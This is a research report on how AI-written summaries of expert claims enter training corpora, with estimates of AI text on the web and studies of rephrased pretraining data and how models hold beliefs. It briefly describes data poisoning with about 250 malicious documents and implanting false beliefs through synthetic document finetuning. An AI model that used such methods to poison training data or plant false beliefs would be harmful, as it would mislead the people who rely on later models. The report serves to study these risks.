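# AI-written summaries of expert claims in training data, and their effect on what later models believe

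## What is the problem, and what does it mean for a model to believe something?

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text, called its training corpus, most of which comes from the public web. People now use language models to summarise what scientists, doctors and other specialists say, and they publish many of these summaries online, where developers collect them to train later models. If a summary dropped a caution or merged two opposed opinions into one, a later model may learn the claim in that form. Each error is small, but enough of them could shape what new models treat as fact.

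*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained text that a language model had generated or revised. The estimate covers every kind of page and includes no separate figure for summaries of experts.

### How developers build a corpus

Many developers release a model without revealing its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, documented the whole process of building its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in unusual detail.

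The raw data came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A small nonprofit runs the archive, which goes back to 2008, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). The Olmo team took 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the archive, the last from the end of 2024. Software first extracted the readable text. Simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text. That left 38.8 billion documents.

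The team next removed exact duplicates, which made up two thirds of the pool. They then kept only the most recent page from each group of near-identical pages and cut long passages that recurred across the corpus. These steps left 9.7 billion documents. A small classifier gave each remaining page a quality score.

The last step was to mix the data. The team sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, trained many tiny models on different blends, and used the results to set the proportions. Common Crawl supplied 76 per cent of the final 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), academic PDFs nearly 14 per cent, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04 per cent. The team also sampled pages with higher quality scores more often. One of its sampling curves drops the bottom 40 per cent of pages and includes each page in the top 5 per cent seven times.

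None of these steps checks whether a page is true or whether a person wrote it. Removing duplicates also does little about summaries, because the procedure looks for shared wording, so fifty differently worded summaries of one paper would normally all remain in the data. The quality score may even favour AI-written text. The Olmo team followed the recipe of an earlier corpus, DCLM. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that DCLM's classifier was trained with model-generated instruction data as examples of good text and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text.

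### How a model learns from the corpus

In the main phase of training, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 3.0 when *p* is 0.05, so the model is penalized heavily for confidently predicting the wrong token.

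Suppose ten pages contain the same opening words about a sleeping aid, and nine continue with "helps" while one continues with "may". If the model has no other information, it minimises its total penalty by giving "helps" a probability of 0.9. The evidence behind the pages doesn't affect this probability. Real models can also use the surrounding text, which differs between a journal article and an advertisement, so a model can learn to favour "may" in the article and "helps" in the advertisement.

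OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining doesn't label statements as true or false; the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and approximates their overall distribution. The research paper behind the post, which has the same title, shows that models would generate some errors even after training on an error-free corpus. A false statement from a model is therefore weak evidence of a bad source. A researcher who blames AI-written summaries for it has to show that the model would have answered differently without them.

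### From an expert's words to a model's answer

An expert makes a claim in a paper, a talk or an interview, and a model summarises it. Someone publishes the summary, a crawler collects the page, and the training-data filters keep it. A new model trains on the page and later answers a question on the subject. The person who asked may publish that answer, where a crawler can collect it too.

Researchers have mostly studied these links one at a time. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the filters by having a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The model was told to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three widely used quality classifiers, which score pages from 0 to 5, all gave the rewritten versions higher average scores; one classifier's average rose from 1.17 to 1.60. At a common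 cut-off of 3, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of documents went from rejected to accepted. The experiment used rewritten pages rather than summaries, but it shows that a model's prose style alone can get a page past the filter.

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has visibly travelled through the later part of the chain. It may have arisen when software read straight across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, according to Gizmodo's *A scanning error created a fake science term*. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that researchers at Queensland University of Technology found the phrase in GPT-3's output but not in that of older models, and identified Common Crawl as its likely source. Claude 3.5, from a different company, produced it too. The phrase has also appeared in published papers, and Snoswell, Witzenberger and El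 Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, consider it nearly impossible to remove. The case involved no AI summary, so it isn't evidence about the start of the chain. The error also came to light because the phrase is absurd enough to search for, whereas a summary that drops an expert's "may" contains no such phrase.

New corpora will likely contain more AI-written text as developers use later crawls. Olmo 3 used crawls up to the end of 2024, while the model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) used Common Crawl data up to October 2025.

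Unintended or unlabelled AI-written text in a corpus is a form of contamination, but many researchers use that word for leaked test questions, where a benchmark's examples enter the training data and a model's score reflects recall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents such leaks for several public models. Poisoning is deliberate and needs an attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested. Model collapse is the loss of rare content when models train on the output of earlier ones, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). It develops over successive models, whereas a distorted summary could mislead the very next one.

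### What a summary can lose

An expert claim has six parts that a summary can keep or drop: the speaker, the proposition, its scope, the speaker's certainty, the evidence, and other experts' view of the claim.

In an invented example, Dr Osei, a sleep researcher, reports that a compound "may" have helped 84 adults with mild insomnia fall asleep faster. Her colleague Lindqvist disputes the finding. An AI summary reads, "Experts say the compound helps people fall asleep."

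| Part of the claim | What Dr Osei's account contains | What the summary contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Dr Osei, by name | "Experts" | Lost |
| Proposition | The compound shortened the time to fall asleep | It "helps people fall asleep" | Kept, but vaguer |
| Scope | Adults with mild insomnia | "People" | Lost |
| Certainty | "May have" | "Helps" | Lost |
| Evidence | A study of 84 adults | Nothing | Lost |
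| Standing among peers | Lindqvist disputes it | Nothing; the plural "experts" suggests agreement | Lost |

Turning one researcher into "experts" is called attribution loss, turning adults with mild insomnia into "people" is called overgeneralisation, and turning "may have" into "helps" is called certainty inflation. The change of tense from "shortened" to "helps" also turns a result from one study into a claim about what the compound does in general.

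The summary could still turn out to be true, since the compound may help most people. A fact-checker who asked only whether the sentence is false might therefore miss its fault, which is that it claims far more than Dr Osei's study supports. A bad summary also doesn't guarantee a misinformed model, because Dr Osei's own paper may be in the corpus too, given the share of academic PDFs in a mixture like Olmo's. A remark in a talk or an interview is less likely to appear there in its original form.

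### What counts as a belief

People disagree about whether a language model can believe anything. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) prefers the word "belief" to "knowledge", which on the traditional view has to be both true and justified. "Belief" is useful here partly because contamination largely involves claims that are neither true nor justified.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in models and used three tests to measure whether the models believed them. Their methods for implanting claims included synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many generated documents that treat a claim as true. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

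- **Use in related tasks.** They asked for code for a smart oven, for safety protocols in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. None of these requests is a question about cake temperature, but a model that believed the claim would answer each of them differently.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its recent training had contained something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another version, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.
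- **Internal representation.** They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numerical activity inside the model, to separate true statements from false ones. They then checked on which side of the line the implanted claim fell.

A model can pass one test of belief and fail another. When Slocum and colleagues instructed a model to accept a false claim, rather than training it to, the model used the claim in related tasks and the standard probe mostly classified the claim as true. However, the model often abandoned the claim in debate. Another model, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, applied the law to physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

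A model's assertion alone is even weaker evidence that it believes something. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a model to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. It took on the identity in 98 per cent of answers, but when a challenger asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it defended the period's false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 marks the model's typical false statement and 1 its typical true one, those beliefs moved by just 0.05. The challenge test also has a weakness, since a model may back down out of deference to the user even if it believes the claim.

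Probe results also need caution, since Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief itself. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that even if models have degrees of confidence, the usual experiments may fail to measure them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four criteria for an internal representation to count as a belief, but leaves open whether models have any that meet them.

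The best recent case for keeping the word is behavioural. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 different questions or decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of them screening patients for kidney disease. They supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is

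logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* capture how that decision depends on the belief. The researchers inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50; weaker models did much worse. These were judgements about cases described in the prompt, so the result supports the use of the word without showing how training text produces a belief.

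Here, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, applies it in related tasks and maintains it when challenged. Researchers with access to the model's internals can use a probe for further evidence. Belief in this sense comes in degrees and implies nothing about consciousness. In the invented example, a model that believes the summary would recommend the compound in a leaflet for shift workers and would keep recommending it after a user mentioned Lindqvist's objection.

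A belief about the world differs from a belief about what someone thinks. A model can believe that Dr Osei thinks a compound may help people fall asleep without itself believing that the compound does. Models have had trouble keeping the two apart. Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) describes tests of 24 models. If a user professed to believe that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, and then asked what fraction the user believed it was, a model might correct the myth instead of answering. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that models did better when the believer was a third person, as an expert in a summary usually is.

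A model's belief about whether a claim is true and its belief about what an expert said can go wrong separately. A model might report Dr Osei's view accurately and still treat the compound as proven, because most pages describe it that way. Or it might learn from a summary that reads "Dr Osei says the compound works", which attributes to her a certainty she never expressed. A reviewer would need evidence on the compound to check for the first error and Dr Osei's own words to check for the second.

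## How much of the web that models learn from is written by AI?

About 24 per cent of web pages contain AI-written text, according to one estimate that includes both old and new pages. Among newly published English pages, the share is between a third and a half. Published estimates vary from 9 to 50 per cent, largely because researchers counted different pages.

### The largest count

The October 2026 study by Visokay and colleagues covers 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The team ranked websites by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with many links from other well-linked sites, and divided them into six tiers. They selected up to 20,000 sites from each snapshot and picked pages at random within each site. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

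In August 2026, 23.6 per cent of such pages contained AI-written text, with a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share barely changed before February 2023, then grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The most linked-to sites, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, had the lowest AI-written share, at 11.6 per cent. The share rose with each lower tier, reaching 27.5 per cent in the last. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, hold about 70 per cent of all pages and account for 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021.

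The AI-written share was 32.8 per cent for English-only pages and 17.0 per cent for pages without English. It was 29.5 per cent for .com addresses, 14.6 for .org, 6.1 for .edu and 5.8 for .gov. These gaps shrank only slightly when the team compared groups with the same mix of other page characteristics.

### Correcting for detector errors

Most of these studies use a detector, a program that looks for patterns typical of a model's prose. A detector can flag a human-written page as AI-written (a false positive) or miss an AI-written page (a false negative). Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written pages it leaves unflagged.

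The flagged share therefore mixes correct and mistaken flags:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 12 per cent of pages, the true share of AI-written pages is 0.09/0.87, or about 10.3 per cent. Out of 1,000 pages, about 103 are AI-written, and the detector flags 93 of them. It also flags 27 of the 897 human-written pages, for a total of 120.

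A small error in the detector's specificity can greatly change the estimated share of AI-written pages when most pages are human-written. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, to flag 1 per cent of human-written benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, when almost no web text was AI-written, it flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of the pages that combined English with another language. In the example above, a false-positive rate of 4.5 per cent would lower the estimated share from 10.3 to 8.8 per cent, and a rate of 28.5 per cent would make it negative, which is impossible.

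Visokay and colleagues suspect that website templates triggered the open model's flags. Early AI text doesn't explain them, since Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period.

They therefore estimated separate false-positive rates for pages of different languages, lengths, domain types and link tiers. They estimated sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that the detector catches, from collections of text known to be AI-written. They then used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the share of AI-written pages together, adding results from a second detector, Binoculars, for pages containing English. The sensitivity figures are weaker evidence, because the open Pangram model caught 72 per cent of the AI-written English texts in one benchmark but only 36 per cent of those in other languages, and the non-English texts were written by models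 from about 2023.

The team refitted the model in 16 other ways. The August 2026 estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent in every version that let AI use change over time and let the detectors' accuracy shift once after 2021. Without that shift the estimate was 27.7 per cent, but the model fitted the data much worse.

In a small pilot, the researchers let the detectors' specificity drift gradually, and the final estimate ranged from 9 to 22 per cent, depending on how much drift they allowed. Flags can increase because there is more AI writing or because the detector now misclassifies more human writing, perhaps because people have begun to write like chatbots. Flag counts alone can't separate the two. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval of 22.9 to 24.4.

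### Why the estimates differ

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing in 10 per cent of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 per cent. The overall share is lower because it includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

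Other researchers looked only at new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled English pages by the month the Internet Archive first saved them (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026). The digital marketing agency Graphite took 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-written only if most of it appeared to be (*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, 2026). Russell, Karpinska and colleagues examined 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025).

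| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with AI-written text | Treatment of detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language, August 2026 | 24% | Corrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Raw count |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the same snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Raw count |
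| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | About 35% | Raw count |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% (mostly AI-written) | Raw average of three detectors |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% | Raw count |

The two figures of 35 per cent aren't directly comparable. Dolezal and colleagues measured what was new in mid-2025, while the Pew figure averages everything published over more than three and a half years. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a machine-readable date, and those pages aren't a random subset of the web. A news site or blog, for example, is more likely to date its pages than a plumber's site is. Because so few pages are dated, the Pew figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages.

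The gap between Pew's estimate of 10 per cent and the 24 per cent found by Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain, because both teams used Common Crawl and the same open Pangram model. Pew's pages were in English, so the fair comparison is with the 32.8 per cent that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages, which widens the gap.

Correcting Pew's count for errors would raise it only slightly. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a sensitivity of 0.72, the formula turns 10 per cent into about 13. The choice of pages matters more, because Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other clutter and dropped pages with little text. They calculate that without those steps their detector would flag 13 to 19 per cent of English pages. Pew's 10 per cent lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. The teams also used different cut-off scores, which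 may account for some of the remaining difference.

Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles has stayed close to 50 per cent since early 2025, yet Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the share across the whole web sped up in the same period. If the web adds pages at a constant rate, a steady 50 per cent among new pages would keep raising the overall share, but the rise should slow as that share approaches 50 per cent, so something else must explain the acceleration. Site owners may be rewriting old pages with AI, or AI use may still be growing on shop and business pages, which Graphite left out. Neither study tests these possibilities.

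All five teams used a Pangram detector, so their results are less independent than they look. Pangram also gave Visokay and colleagues free use of its service and gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant. Russell and colleagues include Pangram Labs staff. Graphite offers a partial check, because it also used detectors from GPTZero and Copyleaks and found a similar trend with each. All three detectors had false-positive rates below 2 per cent on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT.

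A detector's result also doesn't show how much a person contributed. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a writer may use AI only to outline or edit. Graphite didn't test its detectors on AI-written drafts that a person then revised.

### Accuracy and variety

Dolezal and colleagues found that the share of claims refuted by fact-checking did not rise significantly in months with more AI text. They had a model extract up to five checkable claims from each sampled page, and 50 people they recruited looked the claims up. The correlation between the amount of AI text and the share of claims refuted was −0.19 (*p* = 0.27).

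This is weak evidence that accuracy held up. Each recruit checked claims from five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or about eight a month. Only a large change would have shown up in so small a sample. The test also compared months and did not directly compare AI-written pages with human-written ones.

Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 per cent of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 per cent of those labelled human-written. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. AI may not be responsible for the whole difference, since a newspaper that publishes unedited AI text may also check its facts less carefully. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat Dolezal and colleagues' finding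 as reassurance about any particular kind of page.

Both tests checked for false statements. Neither would reliably catch the invented summary of Dr Osei's study, in which "may have" became "helps", because a fact-checker could well find other pages saying the compound helps people sleep and mark the claim as supported.

The evidence on variety is stronger. Dolezal and colleagues converted each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. AI-written pages were on average 33 per cent more similar to each other than other pages were (0.070 against 0.053, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction). Similarity across all pages was also higher in months with more AI text (correlation 0.47). The measure doesn't distinguish pages that share an opinion from pages that share a subject, so some of the effect may come from many companies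 publishing AI articles on the same few topics.

Two of their other results are relevant to how a page presents a claim. AI-written pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. The number of outgoing links per 1,000 words did not change significantly as AI text increased. There is therefore no sign that pages in general have stopped linking to other sites, although a link may not lead to the source of a claim.

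### Where expert claims appear

AI writing is far more common in scientific papers than on the average web page. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.2 million open-access papers. They estimate that by December 2025 a model had helped write or edit 89 per cent of full papers and 68 per cent of abstracts.

Holzwarth and colleagues used word frequencies instead of a detector. From the trend in 2018 to 2022, they predicted that 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025 would contain the word "these". The real figure was 50 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen formula applies here too, if the word is treated as a crude detector with a false-positive rate of 33 per cent. Its sensitivity is unknown but can't exceed 1, so models must have affected at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent, of abstracts. They then searched for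 the set of marker words that gave the highest reliable minimum, and used that minimum as their estimate.

This method helps explain why older figures are so much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) lists an estimate of at least 13.5 per cent for biomedical articles in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues put the figure for abstracts from that year at 31 per cent, and argue that earlier studies reported only the raw gap in word use, which always gives too low an estimate. Their method assumes that human vocabulary would have stayed on its old trend, which they acknowledge becomes less certain every year.

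Other fields and methods give a wide range:

- **Astronomy.** *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share at 87 per cent for the first half of 2026. Almost all the authors who declared their use of AI said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing.
- **Civil engineering.** *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives either 18.8 or 26.9 per cent of abstracts in 2025, depending on the method.
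- **Medicine.** *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) used a detector on articles in *JAMA Network Open* and flagged 11.2 per cent by March 2025. The detector flagged only 40 per cent of the papers whose authors had declared AI use. If 40 per cent is its sensitivity and its false-positive rate is about 1 per cent, the corrected share would be roughly 26 per cent.

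In most of these papers, the AI-written text is probably the experts' own account, polished by a model and presumably approved by the authors. A high share of AI-written text therefore doesn't show that anyone's claims have changed. The location of the edits is some cause for concern, though. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68 per cent of passages from Discussion sections and 32 per cent of passages of the same length from Methods sections. The Discussion is where authors usually say how widely their findings apply and how sure they are.

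There is less evidence about other parts of the web. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 5 per cent of new English Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated, though new articles are a small part of the encyclopedia. It also cites estimates of about 40 per cent for news contributions on Medium and Quora, and 2.5 per cent for Reddit posts up to July 2024.

None of these studies gives a figure for health websites as a group. Russell and colleagues come nearest, with AI use in 11.7 per cent of newspaper articles on health and 16.1 per cent of those on science and technology. Visokay and colleagues estimate about 6 per cent for government and university sites, which publish much official health advice. Pew's figure for both kinds of site is around 1 per cent, but its .gov figure for early 2026 is based on only about five flagged pages out of 669.

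Readers usually can't tell which newspaper articles contain AI-written text. In a sample of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, Russell and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of the authors did not disclose any use of AI. They also describe an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* that a reporter apparently wrote without AI but that contained an AI-generated quotation, probably supplied by the person quoted. Expert quotations in human-written articles may therefore also be AI-generated.

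### From web pages to training text

The latest snapshot has a higher share of AI text than the data that models now in use learned from. Subtracting the growth since January 2025 from the August 2026 figure leaves about 11 per cent. That is roughly the share in the newest snapshot used for Olmo 3, whose other snapshots are older. A developer who relied on the August 2026 snapshot would start with about twice that 11 per cent.

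The share of pages with AI writing also differs from the share of words written by AI, and models learn from the words. Visokay and colleagues found AI writing on 30 per cent of pages with 300 words or more, but on only 15 per cent of those with fewer than 150. This raises AI's share of words relative to its share of pages, but a model may have written only part of a flagged page, which lowers it.

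Search engines show readers relatively few AI-written articles. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports an earlier Graphite finding that people wrote 86 per cent of the articles that appear in Google Search. But Graphite drew its sample of new articles from Common Crawl, so developers can collect AI-written articles there even if few people see them.

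Developers then discard most of what they collect. The Olmo team kept about 4 per cent of its documents, and none of the prevalence studies measured the AI-written share of what remains after filtering. Filtering could lower that share if it removes the small commercial sites where AI text is most common, or raise it if it selects for the tidy prose that models write.

The share of AI text also doesn't show how common AI summaries of expert claims are. An AI-written home page for a dog-walking service counts towards the 24 per cent as much as an AI-written summary of a drug trial. To estimate the number of summaries of expert claims, researchers would have to sample AI-written pages from a finished corpus and count those that report a specialist's claim.

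## By what routes do AI summaries enter a training corpus?

AI summaries get into training data in two ways. Crawlers collect them with other web pages, and developers have models rewrite or summarise web pages to make training text. Developers often publish the prompts they use for this and the number of tokens they produce. The evidence on summaries that crawlers collect by accident is patchier and comes mostly from individual cases.

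### Pages that crawlers pick up

AI summaries of expert work already appear on official websites. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, opens with a summary marked "AI generated". It concerns Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, who invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. She says in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies.

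The AI summary replaces the expert's name with "Researchers at Sweden's Gothenburg University" and leaves out her qualification about when the disease came up. It also describes an eye disease, where Scientific American describes a skin condition. The summary's main point is right, but a model that learned about the experiment only from this summary would get neither her name nor her qualification.

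AI-written encyclopedias are a newer source. xAI launched Grokipedia, which its own model writes, in October 2025. That was too late for Olmo 3 and for FineWeb, Hugging Face's public corpus of Common Crawl pages collected up to June 2025. Developers who use later crawls could collect it. An error in an encyclopedia can also spread further than one on an ordinary page, because some developers generate training text from encyclopedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a dataset, SYNTH, in which every item for memorisation comes from a Wikipedia passage.

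Some scientists have evidently published chatbot output without reading it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that phrases such as "I am an AI language model" have turned up in retracted papers. A retraction doesn't delete the copies that crawlers have already collected. Review articles are a bigger worry than experimental papers, because an author who uses a model to draft one is publishing AI summaries of other experts' work. Model-drafted referees' reports raise much the same problem, since some journals and conferences put reports online.

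Comments can add both errors and corrections to an expert's account. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn scientific papers, explained that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may have come from software misreading a column break. Several commenters wrongly said the site had missed the column break, and others corrected them. Two passed on a rival theory from Reddit. The commenters were presumably people, but a model's comment would appear beside the article in the same way.

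Whether comments end up in a corpus depends partly on how developers extract the text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the procedures behind several public corpora. The procedure for C4, an older corpus, works from the full page, while FineWeb's is designed to isolate the main text and discards parts such as lists of links.

There is little evidence on chatbot answers pasted into forums beyond the estimates of how much text on Reddit and Quora is AI-written. Stefan Baack, a researcher whom Freethink consulted, says nonsense terms can enter models through broad crawls such as Common Crawl or through more targeted data, including Wikipedia, Reddit and research papers. A chatbot answer pasted into Reddit could therefore reach a corpus by either path, but a detector's estimate for a whole site can't show that any particular answer entered a corpus.

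### Text that developers rewrite on purpose

Developers have begun to run short of good web text, so many now have a model rewrite existing pages to get more. The result is called rephrased data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) systematically compare ways to do this. They report that developers rephrased two trillion tokens for the Nemotron-CC corpus, and that pretraining for several recent models included hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

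In each experiment, the team took pages from FineWeb that a classifier had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. A small model rewrote the pages according to one prompt, producing about 10.5 billion tokens. The team mixed this text half and half with original pages, trained a new model on 21 billion tokens of the mixture, and tested it on 12 benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics.

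They tried eight prompts from earlier work and four of their own. The table gives the average benchmark score for some of them, with two sets of unmodified web pages for comparison.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pages from DCLM, the best web corpus tested | 13.77 |
| Original high-quality FineWeb pages | 11.82 |
| FineWeb pages plus mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| FineWeb pages plus tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
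| FineWeb pages plus varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| FineWeb pages plus lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| FineWeb pages plus step-by-step tutorials | 14.30 |
| FineWeb pages plus paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| FineWeb pages plus summaries | 13.01 |

Adding summaries to the FineWeb pages raised the score by 1.19 points, although DCLM's original pages did better. Turning pages into problems, tables and questions helped more than summarizing them. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of that gain may come from the text resembling the benchmarks rather than being better training text in general. Models trained on these formats also did worse than the DCLM model on two tests of everyday reasoning.

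Rewriting can also bring back pages that developers would otherwise discard. When the team replaced half of the high-quality FineWeb pages with tutorials based on pages rated 0 or 1, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. This gives developers a reason to rewrite poor pages as well as good ones, so a dubious health page that a quality filter would reject could enter the corpus as a tidy tutorial.

A small model can do the rewriting. With the prompt for word problems, a generator with one billion parameters gave better results than one with 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76). Niklaus and colleagues then used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion rephrased tokens. The dataset is about 8 per cent as large as the Olmo 3 mixture and took only about 14,700 hours of processor time to build. Adding FinePhrase's tables to high-quality FineWeb pages gave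 a score of 17.18, 3.41 points above DCLM.

### Do hedges and names survive the rewriting?

None of the 12 prompts mentions how certain a claim is or who made it. Some include general instructions that could help preserve both. One tells the model not to add or alter details, and another tells it to keep supporting evidence. Other instructions could have the opposite effect. The summary prompt says "Write a standalone summary without referencing the text", which may be meant to prevent openings such as "This article discusses" but could also lead a model to drop "according to Dr Osei". The prompt for frequently asked questions calls for "clear, direct answers", which could lead a model to answer yes when asked whether the compound in Dr Osei's study helps people sleep. A prompt from an earlier method called REWIRE has the model pretend to be the expert best suited to the task, so the rewritten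 page may sound more authoritative than the original.

Niklaus and colleagues chose between prompts mainly by the benchmark scores of models trained on the resulting text, and one of their results shows that this method doesn't select for careful rewriting. They examined 1,000 math word problems from each of two generators. All of Qwen 3's outputs had a separate problem and solution, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. SmolLM2's text still produced the better model. They think this is because its text was more varied, since 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

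Other developers have checked accuracy more directly, but most of their checks would miss a lost "may":

- **Testing the trained model.** *Recycling the Web* (2025), which introduced REWIRE, reports that adding rewritten pages raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 0.234 to 0.266. This is reassuring about the model's general knowledge. It doesn't compare any rewritten page with its original.
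- **Looking for false statements.** *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes automated fact-checking of 10,000 generated documents, with real documents as the baseline; 1.8 per cent of those contained a verifiable error. Like the fact-checks of web pages, this can miss an overstatement.
- **Comparing the rewrite with its source.** *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that training a rewriter for quality alone made it less faithful, and that adding a reward for faithfulness helped. The checks included overall similarity and the share of names that survived. The count of names would register the loss of "Dr Osei". The similarity score would probably change little when "may help" becomes "helps", because nearly every other word stays the same.

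The best direct evidence comes from medicine. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) reports an audit of 501 pairs of original and rephrased texts from a released medical corpus. A model compared each pair and flagged invented facts, altered negations and changed clinical relations. The researchers then read every pair flagged for invented facts. Most of those flags were correct, and two faults recurred. The rewriter sometimes made up a fluent clinical story when the source was thin or garbled. It also turned hedged statements into confident ones, and in one case reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

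The audit shows that certainty inflation happens in rephrased medical data, but it can't show how often. None of the three flags was for lost hedges, so the researchers found the lost hedges while checking for other problems. A pair whose only fault was a missing "may" could easily have gone unflagged.

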